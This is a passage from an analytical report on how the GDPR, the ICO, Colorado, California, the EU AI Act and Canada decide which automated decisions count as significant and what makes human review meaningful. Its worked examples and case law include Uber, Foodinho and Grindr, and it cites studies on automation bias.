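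It fits the 2023 appeals on drivers' data less well. An unassigned ride is Mike's example of a non-selection, yet the appeal court ordered Uber to explain how it assigned rides. Some of the conflict disappears because Uber's software tracked one-star ratings when pairing drivers with passengers, and Ola used earnings profiles and fraud scores to allocate work. These judgements about a driver carry over from one ride to the next, so they are at least partly positional.

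Pricing is harder to reconcile with the distinction. The appeal court reasoned that every fare contributes to a driver's income, which would be true even if no fare changed the driver's standing. For such cases, Mike separately argues that many small automated steps can together have a significant effect, and gives dynamic pricing as an example. But this argument can conflict with the distinction. A company that used only the distinction would classify each of a thousand unassigned rides as routine if none affected the driver's standing, even though together they may add up to a lost livelihood.

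A single severe loss causes a different problem. On a freezing night, software might give the last bed in a shelter to whoever is nearest, keep no record of the people it turns away and start afresh the next evening. In Mike's terms this is a non-selection because nobody's standing has changed, even though someone it turns away could die.

Less dramatic cases raise the same problem. The GDPR's preamble treats the automatic refusal of online credit as significant, even though the refusal happens once and the lender might delete the application the same day. Mike could reply that the lender has at least assessed the applicant, while the shelter's software only measured a distance. That would explain the credit case, but the refusal would then be significant because of the judgement and what the person lost, whether or not their future standing changed. It would also leave the person outside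 the shelter without protection.

The distinction is therefore more useful for finding consequential decisions than for clearing routine ones. If software gives someone a lasting mark that affects their access to work, there is good reason to treat the decision as significant, but the absence of a mark is only weak evidence that a decision is routine. Even identifying consequential decisions takes judgement, because whether an interest is "substantial" enough is again a matter of degree.

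### The ICO's list and examples

The ICO takes a more practical approach in its guidance, which was still a draft in June 2026. It describes a similarly significant effect as an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. An organisation that is unsure should consider how far the decision affects the person's:

- finances;
- employment;
- health;
- education;
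- housing;
- access to essential services;
- reputation;
- behaviour;
- choices.

An effect on any of these "may" be significant. The list helps organisations check for effects they could easily overlook, such as those on reputation. But its last two items are so broad that they include nearly everything companies automate. A shop that rearranges its website for each visitor affects their choices, if only slightly. The list doesn't specify how large such an effect must be to count as significant.

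One of the ICO's examples is a system freezing a bank account because of possible fraud. The freeze can be significant because it affects the person's finances and may have knock-on effects. It may be temporary, as Uber's blocks were, but the ICO's definition leaves out the EU guidelines' criterion of a prolonged or permanent impact. The ICO's reasoning is closer to the Dutch regulator's than to the district court's.

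In another of the ICO's examples, which resembles Uber's pricing, an algorithm predicts how productive a factory worker will be and sets a rate of pay for each shift. The ICO says that this can have significant effects on the worker and treats it as automated decision-making that needs safeguards. It does not discuss how much the rate varies from shift to shift, so it is unclear whether a variation of 10p an hour would count as significant.

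Two further examples show how much the significance of an effect depends on who is affected. The ICO accepts that a video service's recommendations, based on what someone has watched, may influence what they watch next, but says this influence is typically too weak to count as significant. The other example is an online game that profiles children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing, which can make them feel they are missing out if they stop. The ICO thinks this manipulation is likely to be significant.

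Both products profile their users and influence how they spend their time, but the game's players are children, and its designers exploit patterns in the children's behaviour to keep them playing. The examples don't show whether an effect is significant when only one of those features is present, as in a game that uses the same tactics on adults or a video service that recommends programmes to children in the ordinary way. However, the ICO says that decisions with little impact on most people can be significant for people at risk, such as children, so the children's video service is hard to dismiss as routine.

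### Safeguarding everyone when in doubt

If the same recommendation can be trivial for one viewer and serious for another, a company cannot classify it by looking at the software alone. The ICO advises applying the safeguards to all the decisions unless the organisation is confident that it can accurately identify the people who will be significantly affected.

Suppose an online grocer's software makes 100,000 decisions a month about what customers pay for delivery. The difference is a nuisance for 98,000 customers, but it determines whether the other 2,000, who have little money and cannot leave home, can afford to eat properly. A model that identified 90 per cent of the second group would miss 200 people every month. If the grocer applies the safeguards to everyone, it misses none of them, but it also gives 98,000 people protections they hardly need.

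That burden is lighter than it sounds, because British law does not require a person to check these decisions in advance. Once the grocer informs its customers and sets up a way to complain, most of the work depends on how many people use it. If one customer in 200 asks for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Reviewing all 100,000 decisions beforehand at the same speed would take more than 33,000 hours.

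To separate its customers, the grocer would also need to know who is poor, ill or disabled, which means collecting sensitive information about everyone to protect a few. It would have to keep that information up to date, since a customer can lose a job or break a leg at any time. Offering everybody the same safeguards may well be cheaper and less intrusive.

But the cost stays low only if most people don't ask for a review, and the ICO warns that the people who most need one may be the least able to ask. The grocer's 500 requests could come mainly from confident customers who are annoyed about £2. If everyone has the same rights, the company can't misclassify anyone, but the 2,000 customers still have to notice the problem and complain.

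Read literally, the ICO's rule would also require very large video services to apply safeguards to every recommendation. Among several million viewers, recommendations will almost certainly have serious effects on a few, perhaps because they are recovering from an eating disorder and the service keeps suggesting programmes about dieting. The service probably cannot identify these viewers accurately. The ICO presumably does not intend this result, since it uses video recommendations as its example of decisions that are typically not significant. To avoid it, someone has to decide how many people must be seriously affected before safeguards are required, and the draft gives no number.

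Treating a doubtful effect as significant also restricts a company more in the EU, where safeguards alone are not enough and each such decision needs one of Article 22's exceptions. A British company faces a comparable restriction if its software uses special-category data. Companies in either position have more reason to decide that a doubtful effect is not significant.

Safeguards that people use after a decision also work better for some decisions than for others. The grocer can refund a delivery charge. The employer with 400 applicants could offer a review to all 388 people whom its agent did not invite to interview, without having to work out whose prospects had suffered most. But if the manager fills the post on Friday and an applicant successfully contests the agent's ranking the following week, the employer can correct the ranking and explain what went wrong, but it has already given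 the job to someone else.

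## Fixed lists and point scores for consequential decisions

A legislature can remove some of this uncertainty by listing which decisions are consequential. If the law names fields such as housing or employment, a company can check whether its software works in one of them, without estimating how badly a decision might hurt someone. Colorado, California and the EU have chosen such lists. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire that assigns points to answers, and Britain has kept its open standard but let ministers add fixed rules.

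### Colorado's list of fields

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original act regulated "high-risk" systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

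The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in seven fields:

- education;
- employment;
- buying or renting a home;
- financial and lending services;
- insurance;
- health care;
- essential government services and public benefits.

A price or contract term also counts if it is likely to limit someone's access to one of these in a material way.

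The list is quick to apply, but some of the results are harsh. Groceries are not on it, so an online grocer's delivery charges count as routine in Colorado even for customers who cannot leave home. Software that a charity uses to allocate beds in a night shelter is probably not covered either, since the charity is not the government and nobody is renting a home. The employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. The drivers who sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam wanted data to help prove that they were employees, but in Colorado they might have had to prove this before the employment category covered them.

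Colorado also excludes whole kinds of activity within the seven fields, including advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention. The ICO treats freezing a bank account over suspected fraud as potentially significant. Under Colorado's exclusion, the same freeze would probably count as routine, however long it lasted.

Even when a decision is on the list, the law applies only if software "materially influences" it. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the choice. This test is easier to meet than the "determining role" test in the SCHUFA judgment. A lender that checks a credit score and then asks for payslips would be covered if the score changed whom it accepted.

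The exemption for routine work depends on the same phrase. Colorado's legislators excluded "low-stakes or routine decisions", such as routine scheduling and customer-service triage, but only where these do not materially influence someone's selection or access. Suppose a recruitment assistant has one interview slot left and offers it to whichever of three candidates replies first. It is scheduling an interview but also deciding who gets one, so the employer has to judge the effect and cannot rely on the word "scheduling".

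Colorado's attorney general may clarify "materially influence" through rules that contain presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". Such rules could settle many doubtful cases, though for each one the attorney general would have to decide how much influence is enough.

A company can let software make a decision above Colorado's threshold without a person's prior approval. But it must give notice that it uses the software, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and offer human review on request "to the extent commercially reasonable".

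### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulator started with an open standard and later abandoned it. According to the National Law Review, its 2023 draft applied to decisions with a "legal or similarly significant" impact. A later draft used the term "significant decisions" instead. The final rules cover employment, finance, housing, education and health care, but not insurance or public benefits.

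Over the same period the regulator kept narrowing the range of software covered. In 2023 it proposed to include any system that helped a human decide "in whole or in part", according to LexBlog (2024). In March 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) issued a draft limited to systems that execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. By November, "substantially facilitate" meant that the output was a "key factor", such as a score that an employer used as its main reason for a decision. The final wording, which the agency restates in its *FSOR Appendix B*, covers only software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making.

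A decision now falls outside the rules if a person is properly involved in it. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other information, and have the authority to change the decision.

For example, the November 2024 draft would have applied to a manager who received a ranked list of job applicants and used the ranking as her main reason for choosing someone. The final rules do not apply if she meets the three conditions. In Colorado, the ranking would be covered whether or not a competent person makes the final choice, because it still affects the outcome.

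California's wording also again leaves unclear where a decision begins and ends. If software rejects 340 of 400 applicants and the manager carefully assesses the other 60, she is involved in only 60 of the 400 decisions about applicants. But an employer that treats the whole recruitment as one decision could say she was involved in all of it.

The agency's board approved the rules on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2025). Businesses that already use such software for significant decisions must comply with this part of the rules by 1 January 2027.

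### The EU AI Act's exemptions for routine work

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and migration. A high-risk system is lawful, but its provider (usually the company that developed it) must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 6(3) excludes some systems in these areas from the high-risk category because they do only routine work.

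To qualify, a system must be intended for at least one of four kinds of task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates them:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as filing visa documents in fixed folders or finding duplicates.
- **Improving finished human work**, such as flagging contradictions in a report that an official has already completed.
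- **Detecting patterns in past decisions**, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. The system may not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- **A preparatory task**, such as indexing files or finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

If the system meets one of the conditions, the law treats its risk as insignificant, and the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. But a system that profiles people cannot be exempt, so most software that assesses job applicants does not qualify, however small its part in the process.

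In its examples, the Commission draws the line at software that evaluates documents or people. Sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for is a narrow procedural task, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is not. In recruitment, the Commission would exempt software that organises CV information in a searchable database or finds interview times to suit everyone's calendar. It treats ranking candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking.

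A provider also cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to check it. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. California's rules, by contrast, do not cover a decision that a competent person reviews.

The draft addresses the problem of dividing a decision into harmless steps. If several components together influence a decision about someone, the Commission assesses them as one system, and it applies the same rule to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If an agent marks 400 CVs, sorts them and invites the top twelve, neither the sorting nor the invitations could be exempt. This handles the problem better than a gate that checks one tool call at a time.

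It works less well when an employer assembles the process from separate products. One company may sell the software that scores CVs and another the scheduling tool, and the second company may not know that its customer feeds the tool a ranked list. A customer that changes a product's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can become responsible for the provider's duties, but an employer that connects two programs may not realise it has made such a change.

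The list also doesn't remove the need to judge how much an effect matters. Annex III covers AI that makes decisions about the terms of someone's work, but the Commission says such a decision "needs to reach a threshold of significance". It places the timing of a lunch break below that threshold and a significant change to regular working hours above it. Anyone who moves a worker's shift by half an hour every Friday still has to decide whether that change is significant.

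The draft is clearer than the Amsterdam judgments about the allocation of tasks. Assigning work by distance should generally not be high-risk, but assigning it by a worker's ratings or response times is. Uber's matching software took account of one-star ratings, so it would probably be high-risk under the draft, without anyone needing to calculate how much income each driver had lost.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that an amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).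 It does not appear to have published a final version, and even the final guidelines would not bind the courts.

### Canada's point score

Canada's federal departments must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use software to make or support an administrative decision about a client. The questions cover the system's design, its algorithm, the type of decision, the likely impact and the data (Government of Canada, 2025). Each answer has a point value.

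The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes two totals. The raw impact score measures the risks of automating the decision, and the mitigation score measures how well the department manages them. In the published scoring rules, a department whose mitigation score reaches 80 per cent of the maximum may deduct 15 per cent from its raw score. The result, as a share of the highest possible raw score, determines the level:

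| Level | Share of maximum score | Human involvement in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision |

The level also determines other safeguards. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system that helps officials prioritise claims scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I, with no requirement for peer review or public notice. IRCC (2023), the federal immigration department, assessed an immigration system at 52 points, which placed it at Level II and required the department to have experts review it. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that the government has changed the tool's questions and scoring since launching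 it, so the two scores may not be directly comparable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department wants software to decide who receives a training grant, and that the maximum raw score is 200. The software scores 14 points for the project, 12 for the system, 15 for the algorithm, 9 for the type of decision, 28 for impact and 22 for data. The total is 100, exactly 50 per cent of the maximum, so the software is at Level II and may refuse applicants by itself.

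The department had described the effects of a refusal as "likely reversible", since people can apply again next year. A colleague then points out that the course may not run next year and changes the answer to "difficult to reverse", which adds 2 points. The total is now 102, or 51 per cent, which puts the software at Level III, where a person must make every final decision.

The software and the applicants are the same under either answer, and both answers are defensible. Choosing between them requires the same judgement about reversibility that divided the Dutch court and the Dutch regulator over Uber's temporary blocks. Points make the final step mechanical, but someone still has to interpret the question.

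The deduction also depends on a sharp threshold. If the department has 79 per cent of the available mitigation points, its score stays at 102, but documenting one more safeguard to reach 80 per cent lowers the score to 86.7 and returns the software to Level II. A safeguard that has little to do with an applicant's prospects could therefore remove human involvement from the decision.

Adding points together also lets a low score in one area offset a high one in another. If 50 points were available for impact, software that gives the last shelter bed to whoever is nearest might receive all of them, because a refusal could be fatal. But it might score only 40 points elsewhere, because its method is simple and it uses hardly any personal data. With 90 points out of 200, it would be at Level II and could turn people away without anyone's approval. A rule that sent every potentially fatal decision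 to a person would avoid this, but it would mean giving up the single total.

The score has one advantage over an open standard, because other people can see how the department reached its answer. The two assessments above show which capabilities officials ticked, their scores and the resulting requirements. A critic can object to a particular answer and calculate what difference it makes. But officials can make the same calculation before they commit to their answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invites users to run the tool as often as they need. This helps them improve a design early, but it also lets them find out which answer keeps it below Level III.

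### Lists that a government can change

Britain has kept the open standard but lets ministers settle how it applies to particular kinds of decision. Under Article 22D, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added to the UK GDPR, the Secretary of State can make regulations specifying which kinds of decision do or do not have a similarly significant effect, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament. Ministers could classify the allocation of rides to drivers as significant in one sentence, and nobody would have to argue about whether to count one ride or a year of them.

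Ministers could equally declare it routine, but this power covers only effects that are "similarly significant" to legal ones. A decision that changes someone's legal rights, such as refusing a benefit, stays significant whatever ministers think. However, Article 22D also lets them specify what counts as meaningful human involvement. If they accepted a very light check as meaningful, a benefit refusal would still be significant but would no longer count as solely automated, so the safeguards would not apply.

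The EU updates its list in a similar way. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses, remove them or change the exemptions in Article 6(3), subject to conditions in the Act. Updates make a list less rigid, but an official has to notice a harmful use before adding it. Under an open standard, a person harmed by a new kind of software can at least argue that the existing wording already covers it.

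### The recruitment assistant under each scheme

The table gives the likely result if a private employer used its recruitment assistant for only one of these tasks:

| Scheme | Summarising CVs | Scheduling interviews | Sending rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Routine, unless the summary contains a score or other inference that affects the outcome | Routine, unless it affects who is selected | Routine if it only communicates a decision |
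| California | Outside the rules if a qualified person reviews the output and decides | Outside the rules | Outside the rules if a person chose whom to reject |
| EU AI Act, as the draft guidelines read it | Unclear for a plain summary; high-risk if it evaluates the candidate | Exempt | Probably exempt if a person chose whom to reject |
| Canada | Outside the scheme, which covers federal bodies | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme |
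| United Kingdom | Open standard, unless regulations specify | Open standard, unless regulations specify | Open standard, unless regulations specify |

The lists provide a usable classification for scheduling. They also distinguish sending a rejection from choosing whom to reject, but a gate that checks only the email cannot determine whether a person made that choice.

They are least helpful with summaries. Colorado exempts summaries for human review if the software produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The Commission treats a competence profile that affects shortlisting as high-risk, but would probably exclude a tool that displays someone's unaltered employment history. A one-line summary falls between these two cases. A language model that reduces a CV to twenty words has to select which facts a manager will see. "Ten years in retail,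 two career gaps" will make a different impression from "ten years in retail, promoted twice", though both may be accurate and neither contains a score.

If one agent handles the summaries, invitations and rejections, the EU draft treats them as parts of a single system. If that agent also evaluates candidates, the whole system is high-risk, including the scheduling that would have been exempt on its own. Colorado has no equally explicit rule for combined systems, so a company there would have to work out which of the agent's outputs influenced the selection.

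### Companies that classify their own systems

Each of these lists relies first on the judgement of the organisation that would bear the burden of a "yes". A company that sells a borderline product has a reason to interpret every exemption broadly, and can also change the product to fit one. For example, it might remove the score out of ten from each CV summary but still show the best candidates first. A regulator who read only the product description would see a tool for organising documents, and would have to look at the software's behaviour to see that it ranks candidates.

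Colorado and the EU treat providers' descriptions of intended use differently. Colorado exempts some conversational software if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids that use. The Commission says that banning a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The Commission's approach is safer, given that SCHUFA's contracts typically told lenders not to decide on the score alone.

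New York City offers the best evidence of what happens when employers decide whether a law applies to them. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if its output "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

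For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, and others may have concluded that their managers gave its output too little weight for the law to apply. Since employers did not have to publish that conclusion, the investigators could not tell whether an employer that posted nothing was breaking the law.

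The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the city's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be violations, but the difference suggests that the agency's checks missed a lot.

The EU has a partial remedy. According to the Commission, a provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must write down its reasons before it sells the system and register the system in a public database. Authorities can demand the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. With a similar register, New York's investigators could have seen which companies had considered whether the law covered them and decided it did not. But the duty applies only to providers that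 accept that their system falls within Annex III, so a provider that decides its system isn't on that list doesn't have to register it.

In California, an employer can take its hiring software outside the rules without altering or redescribing it, by having a manager who understands the software's ranking, considers other information and has the authority to change the result. The employer can train the manager in an afternoon and put the authority in her job description. But if she then has two hours for 400 applications and invites the top twelve applicants, an inspector would have to find out how she spent that time to know whether she considered other information, and therefore whether the rules applied.

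## What makes human involvement meaningful

Even a decision with serious effects falls outside the British and EU rules on automated decisions if a person is meaningfully involved in making it. An organisation can therefore concede that its decisions are significant and still avoid the rules by pointing to a reviewer. That is reasonable if the reviewer assesses each case, because the person affected then gets human judgement before any harm occurs. But if the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends, that person gets neither human judgement nor the safeguards they would have if the organisation admitted that its software decides.

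### The ICO's criteria

The British statute mentions profiling but doesn't define "meaningful". The ICO fills the gap in its draft guidance of March 2026, which expects a reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
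- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The final wording may differ, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

A reviewer can satisfy some of the criteria and fail others. A clerk who needs a supervisor's signature to depart from a score has some influence but little authority. A senior manager has the authority, but without training she may not know whether a candidate scored 62 because of weak answers or because the software penalises blank fields. Even with training, she can't consider the data behind the score if the score is all she sees.

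The review must also come before the decision takes effect. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats this as a decision without meaningful human involvement. Even a competent and fair employee would see the case only after the software had decided.

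Designing the software happens too early to count as meaningful involvement. A psychologist who helps an employer choose how much weight to give "resourcefulness" can't make an exception for an applicant whose circumstances the designers didn't anticipate. Typing in an applicant's data doesn't count either if the software then makes the decision alone.

Spot checks fail because most people's cases are never checked. If a manager examines 50 of 1,000 automated rejections, no human was involved in rejecting the other 950 applicants, even if she corrects every mistake among the 50. The employer might learn a lot from her sample about how often the software is wrong, but that does not change how the employer decided the remaining cases.

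Some outputs are also much easier to review than others. The ICO accepts that human involvement is meaningful when a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager can compare the records with the employee's shifts, or ask whether the trains were running. A score for "resourcefulness" gives her much less to check. The ICO says that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge fully. Mike cites the legal scholar Hubková's related argument that programmers' choices build legal judgements into software, where the official using it cannot see them.

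The ICO's list, which it says is not exhaustive, omits time. Mike quotes another scholar, Biber, who requires a "practical opportunity" to reach a different conclusion. In recruitment, a manager with two hours for 400 applications has 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to weigh up a CV, a set of answers and a score, whatever her training or authority.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The best-known dispute about human reviewers concerns four Uber drivers whose accounts the company closed permanently for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. According to *March 2021*,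 WageIndicator's summary of the first judgment, both employees had to agree.

On paper this is a strong form of review, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted it in 2021. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court reports. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which summarises the appeal, Uber had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and made its decision based on that conversation.

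The court reached this conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The fourth driver's case involved the same software and protocols, but the court did not consider that decision solely automated. Uber had given him a personal interview before closing his account, BDK Advokati reports, and that made actual human intervention plausible enough.

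The missing evidence counted against Uber, because Uber claimed that people had done something and only Uber could document what they had done. On the first test, the drivers had to show that ride allocation significantly affected them, and not having the company's data hurt their case. The second test is therefore easier to enforce, provided that someone brings a case.

Still, an interview is an imperfect sign of careful review. An investigator who spends an hour comparing a driver's trips with the map may do more to find the truth than one who phones the driver and reads out an accusation. But an interview leaves evidence, and it gives the driver a chance to mention something the records don't show.

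The Dutch regulator's much larger case against Uber is less useful for judging how good a review has to be. CNIL attributes the 2026 ruling to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions to block accounts. If nobody reviewed those blocks, the regulator did not have to decide whether a review was thorough enough.

### Exam proctoring, food delivery and banking

In May 2021, Portugal's data-protection authority assessed a university's plan to monitor exams with software that would analyse students' biometric patterns through their webcams and calculate how likely each was to be cheating. Professors would use the score to decide whether to investigate, so the university argued that they, not the software, made the decisions. As Mike recounts, the authority disagreed because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and no criteria for departing from them. It thought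 they could end up routinely confirming the software's results.

The professors had full authority to ignore the score but lacked a reason to do so in any particular case. If a student scores 78 per cent for likely fraud and the professor doesn't know what produced the number, the professor must either follow the system or take responsibility for a guess. Guidance would help, but the Kraków case shows that it isn't enough on its own, since Uber's reviewers had protocols with instructions to look beyond the software.

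In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food-delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software gave each rider an "excellence" score, and riders with higher scores could choose their working hours first. Nobody reviewed the scores before they took effect, and the company had not given riders a proper way to obtain human intervention or contest the results. Employees had designed the score and could answer riders' questions, but they did not decide who got the first choice of hours.

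Mike describes two cases in which Spain's data protection authority accepted human involvement as meaningful. In January 2021 it found that CaixaBank's profiling of clients did not fall under Article 22, because employees used the profiles but exercised independent judgement in each credit and pricing decision. The rest of the GDPR still applies when human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22, and the bank had to pay €6 million for failing to inform clients properly about the profiles and for relying on invalid consent.

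The second case concerned the dating app Grindr, whose software flagged content and accounts that might break its rules. In 2022 the authority found no violation of Article 22 because employees analysed these signals before deciding whether to remove content or block an account. Mike doubts that this reasoning is enough after the SCHUFA judgment. Mike thinks the reviewer must have a real capacity and opportunity to disagree, which is hard to believe when a service moderates millions of items a day. At 30 seconds an item, one person can review 960 in an eight-hour day, so a million items a day would need more than 1,000 reviewers. Grindr's volume may have been far lower, but without figures for volume and staff, we can't tell how carefully its employees analysed the signals.

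These rulings also rest on different kinds of evidence. In Mike's account, the Spanish authority looked at what employees did in general, the Amsterdam appeal court looked at what employees had done for particular drivers, and the Portuguese authority predicted what professors would do. A bank that described its procedures convincingly but kept no record of individual cases could satisfy the Spanish approach and fail the Dutch one.

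### The ICO's inquiry into employers

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily described their practices to the ICO for *Recruitment rewired*, which looks at how human review works in recruitment. The ICO concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions without the required safeguards.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, explains that the employers had instead generally seen their tools as supporting decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next stage. But the employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applicants. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring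 candidates.

In the ICO's case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and a manager can also read the candidates' answers. She was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejection of the reds solely automated, even though she clicked the button herself. By contrast, it considers a recruiter meaningfully involved when they go through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and consider other material such as CVs, before deciding.

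The manager in the case study has the authority and the information she needs, and she uses both for the green candidates. A green candidate and a red one may fall under different rules in the same recruitment round, depending on how long she looked at each file. The rejected candidates most need safeguards, but she has the least reason to read their files, because doing so usually takes time without changing her shortlist, whereas reading a green file carefully helps her find someone to hire.

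The ICO's *Key findings* notes a tension between efficiency and human involvement, and says it was most noticeable when employers rejected people. In one of its examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Spending five minutes on each would take one recruiter 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The company presumably uses software to avoid this.

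The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the software decides and provide the safeguards. For a company with 10,000 applicants, the second option is probably more honest and may protect people better. Many of the employers already had a procedure for contesting recruitment decisions that they could build on.

The ICO's inquiry was not an audit, and the ICO did not study outcomes for candidates or report how many employers fell short. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more confident of their practices than the rest, in which case the problem is worse elsewhere. A survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals that the ICO cites gives this some support, since 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

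The inquiry also casts doubt on organisations' claims about their own checking. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. The assessment infers that few British businesses report automated decision-making because many of their systems keep some human involvement. But the employers in the recruitment inquiry would also have said that their managers checked the results.

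### How often reviewers override software

A record of how often reviewers override the software is stronger evidence than a survey. In Poland, job centres began using a computer system in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and could change the profile if it seemed wrong. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, reported that clerks did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Critics attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

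The low figure is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the clerks were inattentive. Perhaps the profiles were nearly always right. The override rate can't settle this because it combines the software's error rate with the reviewer's ability to spot errors. Imagine two offices that each process 1,000 cases, with reviewers who never change a correct output:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
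| Wrong outputs from the software | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer corrects | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 0 | 90 |

Both offices have the same override rate, but the reviewer in office A catches every error and the one in office B misses nine out of ten. A high rate is no more informative, because a reviewer who distrusts computers might change 200 outputs, most of which were right.

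Many workplaces may well resemble office B, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system and some without. They controlled the quality of the CVs and used names and affinity groups to suggest each candidate's race.

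Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated system favoured one race, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought them poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes, so the conditions of a review can make some difference.

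The participants weren't choosing their own future colleagues, and a professional recruiter might have been more careful. But care may not be enough to prevent the bias, because the candidates were similarly qualified and no single recommendation looked like a mistake. The bias appeared only in the pattern across many choices. A recruiter who met all of the ICO's criteria for each candidate might therefore still approve a discriminatory set of rejections.

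Not every experiment finds that people defer more to machines than to other people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three studies in the Netherlands and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring about human review, since an official who defers to a human expert's mistakes would presumably defer to the software's as well.

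### Testing whether a reviewer catches errors

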